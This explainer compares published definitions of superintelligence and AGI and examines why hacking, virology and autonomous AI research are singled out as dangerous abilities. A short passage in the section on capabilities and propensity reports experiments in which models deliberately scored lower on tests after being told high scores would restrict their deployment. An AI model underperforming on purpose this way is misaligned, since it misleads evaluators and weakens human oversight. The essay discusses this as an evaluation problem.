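# Defining superintelligence by surpassing the best human experts, and why hacking, virology and AI research are the domains of concern

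## What does the definition say, and why does it come with three dangerous abilities?

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Writers disagree about how large the margin has to be and which people the AI has to beat. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more modest term for an AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though writers also dispute what that level is and which tasks count. The researchers, companies and governments who worry about superintelligence also watch a few dangerous abilities that neither term singles out, above all hacking, virology and automated AI research, because AI could become dangerous in one of these well before it surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

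### Models, agents and tests

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Developers train a modern model instead of writing its rules by hand. They feed it enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (its weights) until it makes fewer mistakes. The public normally uses a larger product, called a system, built around one or more models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science supported by expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software.

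An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps instead of returning a single answer. Its developers give a model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, plus software that lets it plan, act, check the result and act again. A chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can go to the airline's site and buy the ticket. An agent's actions can therefore do harm before any person has looked at them, whereas somebody still has to carry out what a chatbot explains. What an AI can do also depends on more than the model, because the same model can do more with better tools or with more computing power for each question.

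Researchers mostly measure what a system can do with benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, leading models scored above 90% on a well-known set of undergraduate exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Such scores can overstate a model's ability, because the questions may have been in its training data and because an exam leaves out much of what makes real work hard. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

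A score of 80% also means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes making the comparison fair by giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. The sample would be a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

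Testers could equally choose a different group of people (a different reference class), and that can reverse the verdict. Suppose an AI answers 60% of the questions on a virology test correctly, while ordinary adults get 20% and virologists 70%. The AI is either far above human level or somewhat below it, depending on whom the testers recruited. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) extends this criticism to the whole field, because "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and the sample. Reviews of published baselines have found samples that were small or made up of whoever was easiest to recruit, and comparisons in which people and models did not answer the same questions.

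### What an AI can do and what it tends to do

Benchmarks of this sort measure what an AI can do, not what it is inclined to do. Bengio and colleagues use "capabilities" for the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions, and "propensity" for how it tends to use those capabilities. In their account, people might lose control of an AI only if it is capable of undermining human control, it tends to use that capability harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

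Ability and tendency are easy to distinguish in theory but harder to separate in experiments. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A poor score may therefore reflect a lack of ability or a tendency to underperform, which is one reason it is so hard to prove that a model *cannot* do something.

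Definitions of superintelligence are about ability alone, so an AI can qualify whether or not it obeys its owners or lies to its users. The dangerous abilities are also defined without regard to the AI's intentions. With hacking and virology, much of the worry is that people will use the AI to cause harm, which they could do even if it had no bad tendencies of its own.

### Jagged profiles and dual use

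People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be at least decent at others, but AI has a jagged profile. It is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, including some that look easier, such as folding laundry. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, earning a gold-medal score. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots, and one they were only just learning to do.

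Some of that gap is between mental and physical work, since a robot needs hands as well as a model. But models' abilities are also uneven within purely mental work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten broad abilities that psychologists measure in people, each worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total of 57 doesn't show this unevenness. Later models will have different strengths and weaknesses, but their totals won't show them either.

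The holes are also hard to see from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds on a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to AI. The AI substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar, a pattern the experimenters called a "jagged technological frontier". There is also no good general explanation yet of where the holes fall. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that, in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the system computes them. Without that knowledge, "jagged" describes the pattern without explaining it. An AI's failure at something easy is therefore very little evidence that it is harmless at something hard.

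An ability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmith's skill, for example, can rescue someone who is locked out or let a burglar in, and a lock-picking course can't teach one use without the other. Finding weaknesses in software is also dual-use, because people must find a flaw before they can repair it or exploit it. So is a deep understanding of viruses, which medicine needs but which can also be used to cause harm. Removing such an ability from an AI would remove its benefits too, so anyone who wants to keep them has to manage the harm in some other way, such as by controlling who gets access.

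### The passage that joins the two subjects

The definition of superintelligence and the list of dangerous abilities both appear in the appendix of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about national security. The paper argues that superintelligence could upset the balance of power between states, and that states should deter one another from racing to build it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The appendix answers questions a reader might raise, beginning with "What is AGI?"

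They reply, in effect, that the question is not much use, because they consider AGI too vague a term to guide policy. AI abilities are jagged, which they illustrate with the word "strawberry" (models of the day were notorious for miscounting its letters), folding clothes and driving. If a system is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others, there is no obvious point at which it becomes generally intelligent. So they reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", and for anything short of that they recommend looking at specific abilities. They name three: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

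The definition's wording varies slightly within the paper. In the abstract, superintelligence is AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks"; the executive summary has "nearly every domain"; the appendix drops the word "cognitive". Read literally, the appendix's definition might exclude an AI that could outthink everyone alive but failed at enough physical tasks, such as folding a shirt or driving a car, while the abstract's would include it. The abstract is probably closer to the intended meaning. In a podcast interview later that month, published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks explained the term as superiority in everything intellectual.

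The paper's short definitions compare superintelligence with "humans". In the interview, Hendrycks set a much higher bar, saying that a superintelligence is "vastly better than all the world's experts". Most humans know almost no organic chemistry, so an AI could be vastly better at it than most humans and still be a mediocre chemist.

The three abilities are each described by a different standard, and none requires the AI to surpass the best human experts. "Highly sophisticated" describes the attack, but leaves open how much of the work the AI does itself and which people, if any, it should be compared with. "Expert-level" compares the AI with people, but leaves open whether it must match a typical virologist or the best ones, and whether correct answers on paper count as much as success in a laboratory. An AI that does research without human help is "fully autonomous" even if a good human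 researcher would have done every step better.

Because of these differences, an AI could meet the virology description just by giving advice. Another AI might be better than every human researcher at designing and running experiments and still not meet the research description, because it needed a person to decide what was worth investigating.

None of the three abilities requires superintelligence. An expert-level virology system only has to match specialists in one field, whereas a superintelligence would surpass them in nearly every field. Because AI abilities are uneven, such a system could appear while AI was still poor at many other things, and Hendrycks said in the interview that he expected the various abilities to arrive at different times. Autonomous AI research is the broadest of the three. To run a whole research programme without people, a system would need to program, plan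 over long periods and judge which ideas are worth testing, so it would already be fairly general. AI systems that build better AI systems might also eventually build a superintelligence.

By October 2025 the descriptions had changed. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, again including Schmidt, lists several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, with a separate entry for superintelligence. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and execute multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure such as energy grids and financial systems. "Recursive AI" can carry out the entire AI research and development cycle by itself, creating markedly more advanced systems.

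The virology item no longer mentions a human expert, and its bar is much higher because the AI has to produce something, whereas in March it only had to match a specialist. The cyberattack item is mostly just more precise, since it now specifies the kind of target and requires the AI to carry out the campaign as well as plan it. The two papers, published seven months apart with the same lead author, therefore put the start of the danger at different points, and what a government watched for would have depended on which version it had written into its rules.

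The definition raises the questions of how far an AI must surpass the best human experts, at which tasks, and whether it must outperform a single expert or all of them working together. It also raises the question of why these three abilities deserve particular attention, when persuasion or weapons design might seem to deserve as much. The reasons may differ for each ability. Hendrycks told his interviewer that biological ability is very risky in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower, whereas a country on the verge of superintelligence through automated AI research would threaten the survival of other states.

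## How is superintelligence defined?

Definitions of superintelligence differ in which people the AI must outperform, at how many kinds of task, by how much, and whether it must also be faster or cheaper than they are. These details can greatly change how capable an AI must be to qualify. For example, outperforming the best living chemist is much easier than outperforming all the world's chemists working together, and an AI that only has to surpass people at "most tasks" can still fail at some.

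### Definitions since 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave one of the earliest definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This argument only requires the machine to surpass people at design, so it would also apply to a machine that was hopeless at everything else, although that machine wouldn't meet his definition.

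The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared superintelligence with the cleverest individuals, but required slightly less breadth. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Such an intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't regard them as intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at many things, such as having a real-time conversation.

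In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Read literally, this lowers the bar a lot, because the comparison is now with humans rather than the best human brains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the kinds of superintelligence the book describes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. The guide compares the three to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

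OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence partly by the amount of work an AI can do. It uses the word for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which only helps a reader who already knows what AGI is. It also calls it conceivable that within ten years AI will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This is a forecast and not strictly a definition, but it is the most concrete description in the statement. An AI could match the corporation's output without being cleverer than its staff, if enough copies of the AI ran at once.

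Several more definitions appeared in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs in March, and Hendrycks soon made it stricter by comparing superintelligence with all the world's experts. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also compared it with human experts collectively. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a system "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains, outperforming collective human expertise", which it might do through generality, quality, speed or some other measure. As a bare minimum, Aguirre suggests imagining many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

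In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. They mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody together. The first reading is more natural, and it would extend the ban to some AI that falls well short of superintelligence as Aguirre defines it, even though the institute published both texts.

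The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, has also changed its wording. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, uses "superintelligence" for "vastly superhuman AIs". The news site DIGIT reported the standard as being vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The group's *AI Futures Model*, from December 2025, requires this for "virtually all" cognitive tasks instead of every one, and gives a number for how much better the AI must be.

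In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed what is probably the most demanding standard, comparing superintelligence with an entire field of experts working together for years.

| Definition | Who the AI must beat | Breadth | Margin | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Not mentioned |
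| Bostrom, 1998 | The best individuals | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not mentioned |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Speed is one way to qualify |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Experts | Most domains | Above expert skill; "dramatically" above AGI | As much output as one of the largest corporations |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | "Humans"; in the interview, all the world's experts | Nearly all cognitive tasks | "Vastly better" | Not mentioned |
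| Aguirre, 2025 | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far surpassing" | Speed is one way to qualify |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly outperform" | Not mentioned |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | The best human | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | Three months to prepare, with a large technology company's resources |
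| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better | A tenth of the time or less |

### How much better, and how much faster?

Most of the entries under "margin" are adverbs such as "far", "much" and "vastly", which leave it unclear whether an AI that is 10% better than the best expert would qualify. The exception is the AI Futures Project's definition, which requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

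The forecasters measure those gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, by imagining people's ability at a task plotted on a bell curve. If the best person is 4 standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 30,000, the superintelligence would have to be another 8 above that, at 12. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^32 would be that good, so no real population could contain anyone to compare it with. The forecasters therefore imagine an endless supply of parallel Earths.

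The "median professional" in this definition is imaginary too. It is the median person in a world where everybody who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for that job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how many people enter each profession and how good they are. All this makes the definition precise, but ability in diplomacy or fiction may not follow a bell curve so far beyond anything people have observed.

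Definitions also differ on whether speed alone is enough. An AI that thinks exactly like an average lawyer, but a thousand times as fast, could do nearly three years of legal work in a day, but it would still make an average lawyer's mistakes. If it were equally fast in every other field, it might count as a speed superintelligence under Bostrom's 2014 definition, and Aguirre's wording doesn't rule it out. Genewein and colleagues would exclude it because they require a superintelligence to be better as well as faster.

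Running more copies doesn't always make up for a lack of speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times as fast, while ten people searching separately would be only a bit faster than one.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system roughly as intelligent as the median person, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean one that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't count as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

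A single ASI might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel, and it would be hard to say whether that was one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by choosing a standard so high that the answer doesn't matter. The AI has to outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated knowledge available in 2010. They compare this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The AI has to outperform it reliably, on virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group had 30,000 members, the AI would need to improve on 300,000 person-years of expert work within one year.

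In this definition, a human "collective" means the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole world's population could achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or through a team of the ideal size. Such a group would be much better organised than any real one, including any company or university department.

Such a group would be harder to beat on some problems than on others. Thirty thousand people can test a million chemical compounds far faster than one person, but on a problem that depends on a single idea they may do little better than their best member. *Superintelligence 5* found little evidence on how much more intelligent human systems become as they add people. The standard is also less exact than its numbers make it look, because a summary at the end of the DeepMind paper refers only to "thousands" of experts working for years and doesn't mention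 2010 or how quickly the AI must finish.

Genewein and colleagues consider and reject an alternative, the "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it does virtually as well by itself as with a large group of people helping. That could be a much higher bar, because people might still add something useful long after an AI had overtaken any group working without it. They also think the name is misleading, because even if people could no longer improve on the AI's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things people find worthwhile, so people would be far from obsolete.

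They also say that an AI that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI as they use the terms. I think this is right, in the sense that no human has ever been an expert in everything. A doctor who was also an expert engineer, historian, composer and tax lawyer would be astonishing even if she was never the best at any of them, and she could spot connections between fields that a group of specialists would miss.

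### The Legg-Hutter score

Comparisons with people give little guidance about machines far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues therefore drew on a general measure of intelligence that two of their co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed almost twenty years earlier. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned it into a formula.

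An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else an agent can interact with. The agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that reflects how well it is doing. In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up each time and gets a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

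The score adds up an agent's performance in every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

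The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, since each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as people do in intelligence tests. Almost everybody continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

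A toy version with three environments shows how specialists score. Two take 3 bits each to describe, so each has a weight of 1/8. The third takes 10 bits, so it has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complicated environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in each simple environment and nothing in the complicated one scores 0.125, which is 128 times as much.

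For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below a very basic program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

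Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. It gives them a scale that continues past the human level, with AGI somewhere on it, ASI much higher and AIXI at the end. But nobody knows where people belong on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The score also covers every computable world, including many that nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues mention that the score could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, but then somebody would have to choose those tasks. In practice, their definition therefore relies on the imaginary experts.

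### One AI under each definition

Suppose an AI beats every living expert in 80% of intellectual fields, is about as good as an average professional in another 15%, and is worse than a trainee in the last 5%.

A system that beat every individual expert in four-fifths of fields would not meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which uses the word "all", or Aguirre's definition, which specifies "all domains". It would also fail Bostrom's 1998 definition and the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because four-fifths of fields is not "practically every field" or "essentially all" tasks. Under the DeepMind definition, it would be an AGI because it is at or above the median person's level in most fields, but it would be too uneven to be an ASI. Beating every expert individually also would not show that it could beat tens of thousands of them working together.

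The AI Futures Project's test uses jobs instead of fields, so the gaps matter more. If a job draws on five fields chosen at random, the chance that the AI is superhuman in all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real jobs don't combine fields at random, but the AI would probably still be far below the required 95%.

Bostrom's 2014 definition and the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' abstract are harder to apply, because they compare the AI with "humans", which could mean people in general or specialists. Average professionals are vastly better at their own fields than people in general, so the AI is far ahead of people in general in 95% of fields, which could reasonably count as "virtually all". It is ahead of specialists in only 80%, which is too few. Hendrycks's remark about the world's experts shows that his definition means specialists, so the AI doesn't qualify. Bostrom's earlier reference to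 the best human brains suggests that he would exclude it too.

Only OpenAI's description fits this AI well, since 80% is "most domains". The AI would still need to match the output of a huge corporation. Whether it could depends on how many copies the company can afford to run and whether the weak 5% includes something a corporation needs.

Now suppose the company fixes all the weaknesses, so that the AI is slightly better than the best expert in every field. It would meet OpenAI's standard of skill, but not the definitions that require it to be "far", "vastly" or "significantly" better. Aguirre would call it full AGI. The AI Futures Project calls this level top-human-expert-dominating AI and places it below superintelligence. So people could agree about what the AI can do and still dispute whether superintelligence has arrived.

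### People with better tools

Any definition of superintelligence that compares AI with people sets a standard that rises over time, because people keep learning and building better tools, including AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task.

If an AI is compared with experts who can use it, it can never clearly surpass them. Suppose an AI diagnoses illness better than any doctor. A doctor who has the same AI can pass on its answers, so she will do at least as well as the AI except when she wrongly overrules it.

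The older definitions give no date for the human comparison, so it is unclear whether the people compared with the AI can use AI assistants. The DeepMind paper avoids this problem by limiting its experts to the technology of 2010 and giving them only ten years, which it describes as too little time to build an ASI first. The AI Futures Project also fixes a date, by imagining that somebody drops the AI into the present day.

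Fixing a date keeps the standard constant, but it makes the comparison hypothetical, because nobody can recruit 30,000 experts who have learned nothing since 2010. It also leaves out how an AI would perform against the people it actually faces, who will have AI of their own. A government worried about a rival's superintelligence needs to know whether that system could beat people equipped with the second-best AI, and none of these definitions covers that.

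### Intelligence and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on superintelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better technology. An AI's advantage over human experts may therefore be a poor measure of what it could do to the world, which also depends on what people allow it to control.

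One reply is that the definitions were never meant to measure power. An AI in a sealed data centre could outperform every expert and still have no way to act. Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Many experiments could not be sped up, building things would still take time and energy, and some events would remain unpredictable.

But ability can lead to power. The tasks at which a superintelligence would excel include inventing technology, making money and running organisations, which is how people become powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and suggest that a state which alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. This comparison fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, because the Spaniards had steel, horses, local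 allies and smallpox on their side, not greater intelligence. Both sides can agree that technology gives people power, but they disagree about how quickly an AI could turn its intelligence into technology and whether people could stop it, which no definition can settle.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond people at many of the tasks that matter. Computers are far better than people at chess, but election results depend partly on chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be not much better than trained people at forecasting them. Some tasks have a limit that no intelligence can exceed. Nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, or predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. This is a more serious problem for the definitions, because if people are already close to the limit in many fields, no AI could "far surpass" them in virtually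 every field. A sensible fix would be to require a large margin only where there is room for one, and elsewhere to require that the AI do at least as well as the best people.

### The word in law and politics

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence must be able to work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended settings, towards broad goals. It must also match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that might get round human control. An AI also counts if somebody could easily modify it to meet these conditions.

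The words "matches" and "most" make the comparison with people much easier to satisfy than any in the table, since an AI at roughly the human level could meet it. The other conditions don't involve outperforming people. The bill would therefore exclude an AI that answered every scientific question better than any expert but acted only when asked, though it might include a much less brilliant AI that acted independently and could rewrite itself. This makes the senators' definition closer than the others to Narayanan and Kapoor's concern with power, and it suits a law about losing control of AI.

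A year later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call artificial intelligence of any kind "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that the order changes the name but not the legal definition of AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed the same day, is therefore about AI in general, not hypothetical machines that surpass all human experts. If the order's terminology were applied to the Statement on Superintelligence, the statement would be asking for a ban on all AI.

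## How does AGI differ from superintelligence?

Most writers treat AGI, or roughly human-level AI, as a stage on the way to superintelligence, but they disagree about what "human level" means. Some compare the AI with ordinary adults, some with trained ones, and some ask how much paid work it could take over. AGI can fall far short of superintelligence or be almost the same thing, depending on the definition.

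Strictly speaking, the "general" in AGI refers to the breadth of what an AI can do, not how well it does it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, and that many people who now talk about AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, called the human level "an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to expect human intelligence to be the highest possible.

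### The Levels of AGI

In *Position*, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called the Levels of AGI, which has several steps instead of a single threshold (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It grades an AI on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
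|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

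The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Testers would compare an AI's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level, a general AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't have to do physical work. It also doesn't have to be deployed, because showing that it can do the tasks is enough.

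Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks an AI must pass or set the share of them it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also warn that an AI's level on a test can differ from its level in use. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert, but thought it might be only competent in practice, because most users struggled to write instructions that brought out its best work.

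Percentiles hide large differences near the top. If a million people can program, an AI at the 99th percentile is still worse than 10,000 of them. To be superhuman, it must beat all one million, though any margin is enough. An AI slightly better than the best expert at every task would therefore be a superintelligence on this scale, though many other definitions require a wider margin.

DeepMind still uses the levels, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, its 2026 framework for testing cognitive abilities, builds on them. But DeepMind's researchers have not used the thresholds consistently. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for an AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with the Competent level. The two standards have different comparison groups, even though Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. An AI could match the median human at reading Finnish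 without knowing a word of it, because most people can't read Finnish, but to be Competent it would have to do as well as the median person who can.

Genewein and colleagues also raised the upper threshold by requiring superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. Levels of AGI only requires it to outperform each person individually. Both changes widen the gap between AGI and superintelligence. An AI as good as a leading specialist in nearly every field is now somewhere in the middle, in a region that the 2023 scale divides into Expert and Exceptional AGI.

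### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead compares AI with a well-educated adult. An AGI must match or exceed that person in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. The paper breaks these abilities down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out which results tend to rise and fall together. Most of the major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it, at least loosely.

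The score covers ten abilities taken from the theory, each worth ten points. Many of the tasks used to test them are easy for people. For example, the AI might have to explain what Iran's Guardian Council does, plan a two-week trip around three cities, recall the plot of a film it saw last weekend, or tell which of two musical notes is higher.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
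| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, because the paper describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders might reasonably give it different scores.

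A perfect score is harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten abilities. Plenty of graduates would fall short because they have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat. But the test leaves out professional know-how, so an AI could score 100% without being able to practise law or run a laboratory.

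The scale also stops at 100%, so it can't show how far an AI has gone beyond the human level. GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics in 2025. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Those systems could score no higher for mathematics than GPT-5 did. Superintelligence is off this scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition for it instead.

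### What one zero does to the average

GPT-5's total is an ordinary average of its ten scores, written here as fractions of full marks:

$$\frac{0.9+1+1+0.7+0.4+0+0.4+0.4+0.6+0.3}{10}=0.57$$

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage. Such an AI would have a kind of amnesia, starting each job with no memory of earlier ones. Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text before each task, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would work for jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

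A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5's zero for memory storage therefore gives it a geometric mean of 0, no matter how good it is at mathematics. If it had scored 0.3 for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen only from 0.57 to 0.60, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 0.54.

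Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these approaches. The measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

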